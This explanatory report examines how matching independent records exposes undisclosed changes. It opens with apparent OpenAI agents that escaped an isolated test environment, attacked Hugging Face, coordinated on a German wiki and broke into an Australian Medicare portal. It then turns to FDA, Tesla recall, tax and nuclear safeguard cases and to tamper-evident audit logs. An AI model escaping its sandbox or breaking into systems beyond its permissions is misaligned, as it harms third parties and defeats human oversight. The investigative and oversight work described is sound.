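Von Arx and colleagues believe that different groups of agents posted on the wiki and attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had run both groups, both had used improvised message boards, and the dates were close. The agents on the wiki were doing web research and had permission to read the internet, while those that attacked Hugging Face were working on cybersecurity tests and had escaped from an isolated environment. Redwood Research, which took part in an outside review of the attack, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the second group's message board between 8 and 13 July.

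OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published their final reports on 26 August. Neither report explicitly mentioned the wiki, but this is poor evidence of concealment because the review covered roughly the week of the attack. The main activity on the wiki had ended on 22 June, and the last edits, on 1 and 2 July, came about a week before the attack began.

Three AI-generated entries in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, show how matching can go wrong. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) attributes the wiki posts and the Hugging Face attack to the same agents. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the wiki activity to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. Someone who matched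 incidents by date would count three takeovers of the wiki, including two before the agents existed.

### Matching requests to a test question

The AI research organisation Transluce found further traces in records the agents left by using other people's tools. One of these tools was urlquery.net, a security service that opens a link in its own browser and publishes a report of what happened. Agents could use it to reach pages they could not open themselves. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

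The scans included failed attempts to break into three providers of public data. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on two of them, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the agents on the German wiki because the targets, methods and dates matched. They did not make the same direct link for the third, a digital library at the University of New Mexico. The wiki supports the Australian match, since an agent asked there for the institute's prescription data on 21 June, and the scans of the institute's site date from 20 and 21 June.

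Cable and colleagues found agent-like activity from 6 March, when someone tried increasingly elaborate ways to obtain Thai drug-enforcement statistics. The same technique appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April, and these requests fell sharply on the same day as the activity on the wiki. Simpler searches from November 2025, for Thai government data and old theme park statistics, fitted the pattern less well, so the researchers were less sure that the same agents had made them.

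A week later, the team published a match that did not depend on names or addresses. The Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt fetches a page when a visitor asks for a copy, and it records each request. On 17 June it received more than 200,000 requests for pages on a US Department of Education website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) compared these requests with DeepSearchQA, a public set of difficult research questions from Google.

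One question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors in 2017–18 relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of race-based bullying. The requests contained the education website's code numbers for that school year, for victims of race-based bullying, and for South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia. There are 230,300 ways to choose four states from fifty, so a chance match on the states alone would be very unlikely.

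This is strong evidence of what the requesters were trying to do, but it doesn't identify them, because anyone can download the question. For the same reason, Google's authorship of the question is no reason to suspect Google. The link to OpenAI came from other evidence, including more than 10,000 requests with a tag that began with "oai", 99.6% of which used the codes for the bullying question. The sender chose the tag, as with the names on the wiki, but it is more persuasive here because OpenAI had already admitted that its agents were writing to other people's sites in the same weeks.

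The archive also held 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada made on 28 May and 9 June, apparently for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained what looked like crude, failed attempts to break in. The method and timing resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Cable and colleagues declined to confidently attribute the requests to the company. This was sensible, because another developer's agents could easily have pursued an obscure question using a popular workaround.

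### Missing and contaminated records

The security company Asymmetric Security re-examined the public evidence over a weekend. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had reached test versions of several organisations' websites, which staff normally use to prepare updates. Some requests returned data, all of it publicly available as far as the team knew. The team also found attempts to open configuration files, but no evidence that any succeeded.

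Majid and colleagues concluded that public information could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods left records that were later erased or that outsiders could not open. Cable and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about urlquery.net, which also allows private scans. Both teams examined many of the same archived requests, so their agreement mainly confirms their interpretation of those records. Neither team could learn much about requests the archives never stored.

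After publication on 4 September, anyone could read how the agents named themselves and write fake posts in the same style, so a familiar name or phrase in a later post is much weaker evidence than it would have been in June. Some other records are just as easy to contaminate. According to Inc. Russia, the University of Toronto's link shortener, which agents had used for storage, lets any visitor add entries to its statistics page and does not check them. Curious readers can also affect the evidence, because everyone who opens DseWiki adds an address to its public log.

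Records reliably dated before 4 September mostly avoid this problem. Von Arx and colleagues also published their own copy of the wiki data, which later visitors to the wiki cannot alter and others can use to check the analysis. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI models can reproduce the report from the same logs. Records from after 4 September need more caution. The scans that Cable and colleagues collected run until 16 September, and the team took them as a sign that agents might still be using the service. However, imitators or people trying out the published methods could have produced some of the scans from the last twelve days.

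### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

OpenAI first responded to Reuters on 4 September. It said that it could not comment on a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had refused its request for a copy. It denied a claim by unnamed sources that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. In a statement the next day, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to examples of misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended) that it had already published. It argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised a framework within weeks.

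OpenAI did not say when it learned of the wiki. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks, but the visitor log suggests someone at the company knew on 21 June, almost eleven weeks before the report. Both may be right, because engineers could have stopped the agents long before executives heard about them.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it had received the report. As Nolan notes, the AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days in the most severe cases. Outsiders did not know when OpenAI had discovered or reported the incident, so even if it was serious enough for a deadline to apply, they could not tell whether OpenAI had met it.

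A more serious case became public on 23 September, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted him as saying that, at that stage, no personal information was believed to have been accessed. The agent had been researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public files.

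Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), a Japanese report on the breach, is the source for the meeting on 1 September.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
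| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister and does not mention it |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
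| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | The prime minister announces it |

OpenAI notified the agency 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after documenting it. Albanese called the delay "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That article dates the breach to 18 June, and Mynavi News dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August. Both dates are a day earlier than in the Australian timeline, probably because of the time difference. Early morning on 19 June in Canberra was late morning on 18 June in California.

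Cable and colleagues published their urlquery.net findings on the day of the announcement and thought the findings probably overlapped with it. The overlap is only partial. Their scans show failed attempts against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, at least a day after the break-in at the separate Medicare portal. Albanese said the agents might also have affected the systems of three other bodies, including the institute. The public scans support what he said about the institute, but the main evidence for the Medicare breach came from OpenAI's review.

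On 9 September, Reuters quoted OpenAI as saying that its review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach about four weeks earlier, and it sent its email to Services Australia on the same day as the Reuters report, California time. The statement may have been accurate, since one agent in a statistics portal was a much smaller event than hundreds attacking a company. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that OpenAI knew of no other break-ins.

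## How well has record matching worked in medicine, cars, tax and nuclear safeguards?

Researchers could trace OpenAI's agents because an obscure wiki happened to publish its logs. Officials in medicine, road safety, tax and nuclear safeguards rely less on luck, because laws and treaties require people to file records that others can compare. None of these fields has a reliable figure for the share of undisclosed changes that matching finds, since nobody knows how many it misses. Matching works almost perfectly for American wages, but it left a question about North Korea's plutonium open for at least ten years. Differences in the records help explain why the results vary so much.

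### Joining medical device databases

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through a "510(k)" clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for which the manufacturer shows that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA gives every application to sell a medical device a number, which can appear in its separate databases of decisions, adverse events and recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* joined these databases to the FDA's public list of AI devices, covering authorisations from September 1995 to July 2023. The researchers looked up the decision behind each entry, then searched for its number among recalls and reports of harm or malfunction. Because the records shared an exact number, they did not need to score how closely names and addresses matched.

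However, the number identifies an FDA decision, not a version of the software. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* examined 69 AI devices for detecting, diagnosing or triaging disease, and found eight products that manufacturers had improved and resubmitted under the same name. Each resubmission gets a new number, so a search for the old number misses problems reported under the new one. Smaller updates often need no new submission, and several versions then share a number. A report of harm with a missing or wrong number cannot be matched to the right device by number.

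Missing links matter less when the result is lopsided. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* checked all AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 against published studies and trial registrations. It found the registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so it could have missed trials that manufacturers had not linked. Even a few dozen missed trials would still leave the vast majority of devices without a trial.

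### Marketing claims and clearance summaries

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared manufacturers' marketing with FDA records for 119 devices with substantial software that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. It classed 15 devices (12.6%) as discrepant because the marketing described AI but the clearance summary did not, and the device was missing from the FDA's AI list. Another eight were "contentious" because the marketing only hinted at AI with words such as "smart". The other 96 were consistent.

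The 12.6% figure understates the problem among products sold as AI, because it includes 52 consistent devices with no mention of AI in either place. Of the 59 devices with a clear AI claim in their marketing, 15 (about a quarter) were discrepant.

Nobody established what caused the 15 discrepancies. A manufacturer might have added AI after clearance, which would be a real change. It might also have marketed ordinary software as AI, or written a vague summary of a feature that the FDA had examined. One of the 15, the NovaGuide 2 ultrasound system, was advertised as having "cutting-edge AI", while its summary mentioned an algorithm without calling it AI. This discrepancy seems at least partly a matter of how AI is defined. Clark and colleagues stressed that they were not suggesting the devices were unsafe.

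The researchers also had to go through the summaries by hand because the FDA's website offered no keyword search for them. Some companies showed marketing material only to potential buyers. The results cover a few months of clearances more than four years ago, so they are weak evidence of how common such mismatches are now.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that expects to update its software can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. According to Clark and colleagues, the FDA included the idea in an AI action plan in January 2021. Congress wrote it into law at the end of 2022.

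These plans let manufacturers retrain a device without filing a new application each time, but they remove a public record. Outsiders who notice that a device behaves differently and find no new clearance can no longer infer that the manufacturer skipped a step. They would need to know what the plan allows. The EU's rule on substantial modifications creates the same problem.

The cause of a change in a device's results may also be missing from the device's own records. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening system that began calling back three times as many women for further tests. The AI model had not changed, but a software update to the X-ray equipment had subtly altered the images. Someone who checked only the AI product's records would have found no update to explain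 the shift, and might have concluded that the manufacturer was hiding one.

### Tesla's updates and the missing recall notices

In late September 2021 Tesla sent some of its cars a software update that helped Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, was already investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla whether it would file a recall for the update and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. American manufacturers must notify NHTSA within five working days of when they knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, even if they can fix it remotely.

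An update without a recall notice is a discrepancy, but it may be innocent, since a company may improve a system that has no defect. NHTSA therefore asked which events had led to the update, which cars had received it, and whether it would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. It also asked how many owners had requested to join the test of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced driver-assistance system, and how Tesla chose among them. Failing to answer could cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day.

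The investigation led to a recall, but only in December 2023, 26 months after the letter. The recall covered about two million Tesla cars, across every model with any version of Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says the agency reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The recall concerned Autopilot's weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention, so it did not settle whether the emergency-light update had needed its own notice. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla the same question in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) about two later updates, one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes.

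The dates of a fix and a recall do not show on their own whether the recall was filed late. According to Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix*, a blog post by a seller of car accessories, Tesla began sending out a power steering fix on 19 October 2023 and filed the recall 16 months later, on 19 February 2025. The legal deadline is five working days, but it runs from when Tesla knew or should have known that the fault was a safety defect. Some fixes never lead to a recall. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* reported that NHTSA had closed a case after Tesla updated the software, because the incidents were rare and minor.

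### Did the fix work?

Because NHTSA tracks recalls by vehicle, it can compare crashes with the software installed at the time. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars in the Autopilot recall had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But in the remedy's first months, NHTSA found 20 crashes in cars that had it installed. NHTSA also learned that Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one part of the remedy after releasing it, so "remedied" did not always refer to the same software.

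Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because two million cars drive so far that some will crash whatever the software does. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would let it compare crash rates. CBT News reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was examining how Waymo's robotaxis behave around school buses, and that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed a software remedy in November 2025. Judging that remedy would likewise require knowing how far the cars drove near school buses before and after it.

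### Late and incomplete crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, many of them within one or five days of learning about the crash. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry because many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

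In October, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which listed more than 100 report numbers. Tesla had to give the date it first learned of each crash, because the reporting deadline runs from that date and not from the crash itself. NHTSA also requested a chronology of system outages, which it could compare with the reporting delays. It cited a newspaper article about a crash that killed four people and asked why Tesla had not reported it.

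The shared report numbers let outsiders follow part of this work. Report 13781-7181, for example, appears both on the list of possibly late reports and among the crashes in NHTSA's investigation of how FSD performs in glare and other poor visibility. Anyone can make this match in seconds without knowing where the crash happened or who was driving.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) includes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported on 27 June 2024, 212 days later. The day after reporting it, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras cannot see properly. By March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it. NHTSA moved the case to a more advanced stage, in which it planned to ask for this information. Even a regulator that can demand documents and fine a company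 can therefore lack the two facts it most needs to match an update with crashes.

Some reports may have been late or missing because Tesla did not know about the crash. A car cannot send data if it has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna, and Tesla mostly receives crash data when an airbag or similar device has fired. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes in other sources that Tesla's data link had missed. It also thought limits in how Tesla labelled its internal data could have led to under-reporting in the visibility investigation. These gaps are a reason to keep collecting crash reports from police and drivers, and they make a missing report weaker evidence of concealment.

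Journalists have matched the public versions of Tesla's reports with local news, with mixed success. In May 2026, a Model 3 crashed in Clute, Texas, and its driver died. The police at first suspected a medical emergency and did not mention driver assistance. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026), retelling an investigation by the news site Electrek, reports that Tesla's filing listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" and a speed of 104 miles per hour before the crash.

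However, Tesla had redacted the crash description and the software version, so readers could not tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or FSD, or whether a recent update might have played a part. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised the same concern in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. According to OhMyGeek!, NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's reporting was still open in September, more than a year after it began.

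### Income that two people report

American employers report each worker's wages to both the worker and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), with a taxpayer number that links the two reports. Workers then report their wages with 99% accuracy, according to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. For income that third parties report little or not at all, such as some farm, rental and self-employment income, the net misreporting rate is about 55%. *IRS Releases Updated Tax Gap Analysis*, by the American budget think tank CRFB, defines this rate as misreported income divided by the income that people should have reported.

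Part of this contrast has other causes. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so workers have little to gain from underreporting them. People who want to hide income may choose self-employment. The figures alone do not show how much of the difference is due to matching.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) provides better evidence, from an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers from both groups. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on how much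 third-party-reported income they declared.

This is probably because taxpayers already knew the authority would notice if their wages did not match their employer's figure, so they learned nothing new from the letters. Matching had already prevented most false reports. A low number of mismatches can therefore mean either that a system works very well or that it detects very little. The random audits made it possible to distinguish the two because they covered returns that had not been flagged.

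Random audits are also expensive, and their results go out of date. The IRS (2024) projected that Americans failed to pay about 15% of the tax they owed for 2022 on time, or $696 billion. These are the latest official figures because the IRS delayed the update due in autumn 2025. The IRS based the projection largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and assumed that people still behaved in much the same way. It also reported that the share of tax paid on time had remained steady, but this is weak evidence that behaviour had not changed, because the projection largely assumed this.

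### Accounting for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors check a physical quantity. A plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium is in stock and how much enters and leaves, and inspectors then measure what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and ends with a measured 54.4 kg. Its books show that it should have 55 kg, so 0.6 kg is unaccounted for. If the combined measurements are accurate only to within 1 kg, a gap of this size is unremarkable. The European Nuclear Society's *material unaccounted for* defines the term as a difference between the real inventory and the books, which is not the same as a theft.

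Measurement error limits this method at large plants. A 1% uncertainty on 800 kg of plutonium is 8 kg, which the IAEA considers enough to make a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and they check the material's composition as well as its weight.

The composition of nuclear material was decisive in the North Korean case. North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May it declared its nuclear material. The declaration included a small amount of plutonium, which North Korea said it had extracted from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Extraction separates the fuel into plutonium and radioactive waste, and both keep traces of how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should indicate the same length of time.

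IAEA (1993), a statement by its director general, Hans Blix, to the UN Security Council, describes the plutonium and the waste as "like two gloves which don't match". The mismatch implied that there was other plutonium and other waste. The samples also suggested several operations instead of one, but they could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

Blix told the Security Council that errors in declarations are common and that closer investigation normally clears them up. Some of North Korea's minor inconsistencies had disappeared this way. To investigate the major ones, the IAEA looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium because each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images from another party pointed to two possible stores. At one, officials had seen a one-storey building with military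 equipment, but earlier images showed a lower storey that landscaping now concealed. The other had been covered with earth and planted with trees. Officials also visited a third site, concluded that it had nothing to do with nuclear work and dropped it from the investigation.

In February 1993 the IAEA formally asked to inspect the two suspected stores. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that on 1 April its board found that North Korea had broken its agreement by denying access, and that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had built a weapon, and it did not establish how much plutonium was missing.

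Inspectors then risked losing other evidence to delay. In May 1994, the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* reported that they had been unable to take proper samples at a reactor and might soon be unable to tell whether North Korea had diverted plutonium from it. Ten years after the original declaration, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify that the declaration was correct and complete.

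### Conditions for success, and where AI meets them

Matching worked best where records shared an identifier, someone with separate knowledge had filed one of them, both measured the same quantity, and an official could demand an explanation. AI meets these conditions unevenly:

| Records | Common identifier | Independent reporter | Defined quantity | Power to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI in the US | Submission number, but often no software version | Hospitals and patients, for harm | Counts of events; no unit for a software change | FDA |
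| Driver assistance in the US | Vehicle and crash report numbers | Police, drivers, journalists | Crashes, distance driven | NHTSA, with daily fines |
| Wages | Taxpayer number | Employer | Dollars | Tax audit |
| Self-employment income | Taxpayer number | Often none | Dollars | Tax audit |
| Nuclear material | Facility and batch records | Inspectors, satellites | Kilograms, composition | Special inspection, which a state may refuse |
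| AI services | Model names, often aliases | Customers who store answers | No agreed unit | Regulators for some duties; none for researchers |
| AI data centres | Addresses, permit numbers | Utilities, chip sellers, satellites | Megawatts, number of chips | Permit authorities, for power and pollution |

Record matching depends heavily on an independent reporter. Self-employed Americans have taxpayer numbers, they earn dollars and the IRS can audit them, but misreporting is still very common because they have no employer to report their income. For AI, independent reporting is strongest on hardware, because utilities and chip sellers keep their own accounts and have their own reasons to keep them accurate. Customers play the same role for public AI services. A model that a developer uses only internally has no such reporter, and outsiders learned of OpenAI's agents only because the agents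 strayed onto other people's websites.

The reporter must also have a reason not to repeat the company's version. An employer that claims wages as a business cost has a reason to report them, but one that pays in cash may prefer to report nothing. Similarly, a cloud host that earns much of its revenue from one AI developer may be reluctant to contradict it.

A common identifier would be the easiest condition for AI companies to meet. They could print the same version code in the release notes, the safety evaluation, every API response and any incident report, and researchers could then join these records as easily as they join the FDA's. The cases from medicine and cars suggest that the code must change whenever the software does, unlike an FDA number, and must remain visible in public reports, unlike the software version in Tesla's.

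The lack of a defined quantity to measure in AI is a harder problem. Plutonium has a mass that doesn't depend on how anyone describes it, whereas two honest people can disagree about whether a product contains "AI" or whether an update is "material". Computing capacity is closer to a nuclear quantity, because a given number of chips can do only so many calculations in a month. But calculations leave no material to measure afterwards, so inspectors would need records made at the time. A developer can also copy a model's weights to a second data centre without removing them from the first, and an inventory of the first would still balance.

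Even excellent evidence may not resolve a discrepancy if investigators have no power to follow up. The IAEA had samples, satellite images and a treaty, but could not resolve the discrepancy it had found after North Korea refused entry. Researchers who study AI services usually have weaker evidence and can only ask companies for answers. Companies can ignore them, as some did when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked about shifts in outputs. By contrast, NHTSA's letter to Tesla about late crash reports set a six-week deadline and mentioned penalties of up to $27,874 a day.

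## What makes an audit trail trustworthy?

An audit trail with the right entries could have shown NHTSA when Tesla released its camera-visibility update and which cars received it. But the company that makes a change usually also records it, so readers need assurance that nobody has edited the record since. Cryptographic methods developed decades ago make it practically impossible to alter an old entry unnoticed, but they cannot establish that the entry was true or that the company recorded everything.

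### What an entry should contain

An outsider can match an entry with other records only if it identifies one version of the system at one time, in terms that other people also use. Five fields cover most needs:

| Field | Invented example | Use in matching |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version identifier | A code calculated from the model's files | Joins the entry to API responses, evaluations and incident reports |
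| Time | 3 May 2026, 14:20 UTC | Comparison with answers stored before and after the change |
| Configuration | System prompt, filters, routing, number precision, inference budget | Covers changes that leave the weights alone |
| Party responsible | The host's deployment team | Separates the host's changes from the developer's |
| Retention period | Until 3 May 2036 | Deadline for requesting the supporting files |

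Using a single time zone avoids confusion like that over the date of OpenAI's Medicare breach.

EU law requires some of this for high-risk systems. *Article 12* of the AI Act, which the European Commission has published online, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations that could create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition cameras. These fields cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result, but not the software version.

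The Council of the EU's text of the Act requires providers and the organisations that use their systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. Providers must also keep technical documentation, including records of changes that an outside assessment body approved, for ten years after a system reaches the market. Authorities can obtain the logs through a reasoned request, but these articles don't give the public access.

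Six months is a short time to keep logs that an investigation may need. Tesla took 212 days to report one fatal crash. With a similar delay, the provider of a high-risk system could have legally deleted the logs a month before anyone asked for them. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain data and documents, but this helps only if the order arrives before the logs are deleted. The logging rules, like the other high-risk requirements, do not apply yet, and none of these articles requires a company to make its logs tamper-evident.

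### How a hash chain exposes an altered entry

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash.

In a hash chain, each new hash depends on both the new entry and the previous hash. Suppose a company records what percentage of questions it routes to a smaller, cheaper model. As a toy hash function, multiply the previous code by 7, add the new figure and keep the last two digits:

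| Month | Entry | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 40 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| April | 30 | 7 × 40 + 30 = 310 | 10 |
| May | 45 | 7 × 10 + 45 = 115 | 15 |

If the company later changes the March entry to 10, the codes become 10, 00 and 45. A customer who wrote down "15" in May can tell that someone has altered the log, even if they never saw the original entries.

The toy function is easy to cheat. If the company also changes the April entry from 30 to 40, the final code is 15 again. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can find a compensating change like this one.

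The company could still recalculate the whole chain, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter but valid chain, so someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash. The outside copy also proves that the entry existed by the time the outsider received it. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces this kind of time-stamping to work by Haber and Stornetta in 1991. Including something nobody could have predicted in the entry also sets an earliest possible date. For example, if an entry contains Monday's closing share prices and its hash reached an outside archive on Tuesday, it must have been written between Monday's close and the hash's arrival.

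Hackers are a separate threat because they may want to hide a break-in from the company itself. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) builds on early designs for this problem by Schneier and Kelsey and by Bellare and Yee. In "forward-secure" logging, the system regularly replaces its secret key and destroys the old one, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries.

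Hash chains add very little time to an AI workflow. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that recording an event in a hash chain took 93 times as long as adding it to an ordinary list, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second, or one every 22 microseconds. Steps in an AI workflow, such as running a model, typically take tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

Publishing hashes also partly addresses the concern that detailed logs would expose trade secrets. A company that edits its system prompt on 3 May can publish the new prompt's hash instead of its text. In a later dispute, it can show the prompt to a regulator, who recalculates the hash and confirms that the company had committed to that text by 3 May. If an entry is short, such as a whole percentage, anyone could work it out by hashing every value from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random number to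 the entry before hashing it prevents this.

### Finding one entry among a million

Checking a long hash chain means working through every link. A Merkle tree is much faster to check. The log-keeper hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Eight entries produce eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

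Suppose a customer has entry 3 and the root of an eight-entry log, and wants proof that the entry is in the log. The log-keeper supplies three hashes:

| Customer has | Log-keeper supplies | Customer calculates |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 | Hash of entry 4 | Hash of entries 3–4 |
| Hash of entries 3–4 | Hash of entries 1–2 | Hash of entries 1–4 |
| Hash of entries 1–4 | Hash of entries 5–8 | Root |

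If the result matches the root the customer already holds, entry 3 is in the log. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to the actions of AI agents, cites Crosby and Wallach's finding that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

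A similar calculation can establish that a log has gained entries without any old ones being changed or removed. If the log had four entries in March and has eight now, a customer who kept the March root already has the hash of entries 1–4. The log-keeper supplies the hash of entries 5–8, and hashing the two together must give the new root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives a formula by which such a proof takes at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries.

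### Certificate Transparency

The best-known public log of this kind protects websites. When a browser connects to google.com, it needs evidence that the encryption key it receives belongs to Google. Companies called certificate authorities provide this evidence as signed certificates. In June 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. Attackers used some of them to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. Website owners had no reliable way to learn that someone had issued a certificate in their name.

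Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, and Google launched the first log in March 2013. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public, append-only logs and receives signed timestamps. Browsers can reject certificates that lack these timestamps, and website owners can search the logs for their domain names.

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, issued a pre-certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google discovered it through Certificate Transparency logs, one run by Google and another by the certificate authority DigiCert. The pre-certificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think users were at risk.

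According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec's first report had missed most of the certificates. After another audit, the company announced a further 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

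At the time, Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, a premium type, so many other certificates may never have reached a log. Google told Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, and Chrome extended the requirement to every certificate authority in April 2018.

### Linking a log to a running model

An AI developer could log model versions in the same way, using a hash to identify each version. Replicate uses such hashes as its version codes and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that someone who recorded the hash during an evaluation can later verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical. This still relies on Replicate to run the version the customer requested, because a hash identifies a file but can't confirm that a remote server ran it.

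A developer can also sign a model's hash with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that it came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since. Signatures are useful for open-weight models, which often pass through other companies' websites. Users of a closed service never receive the file, so they cannot check it this way.

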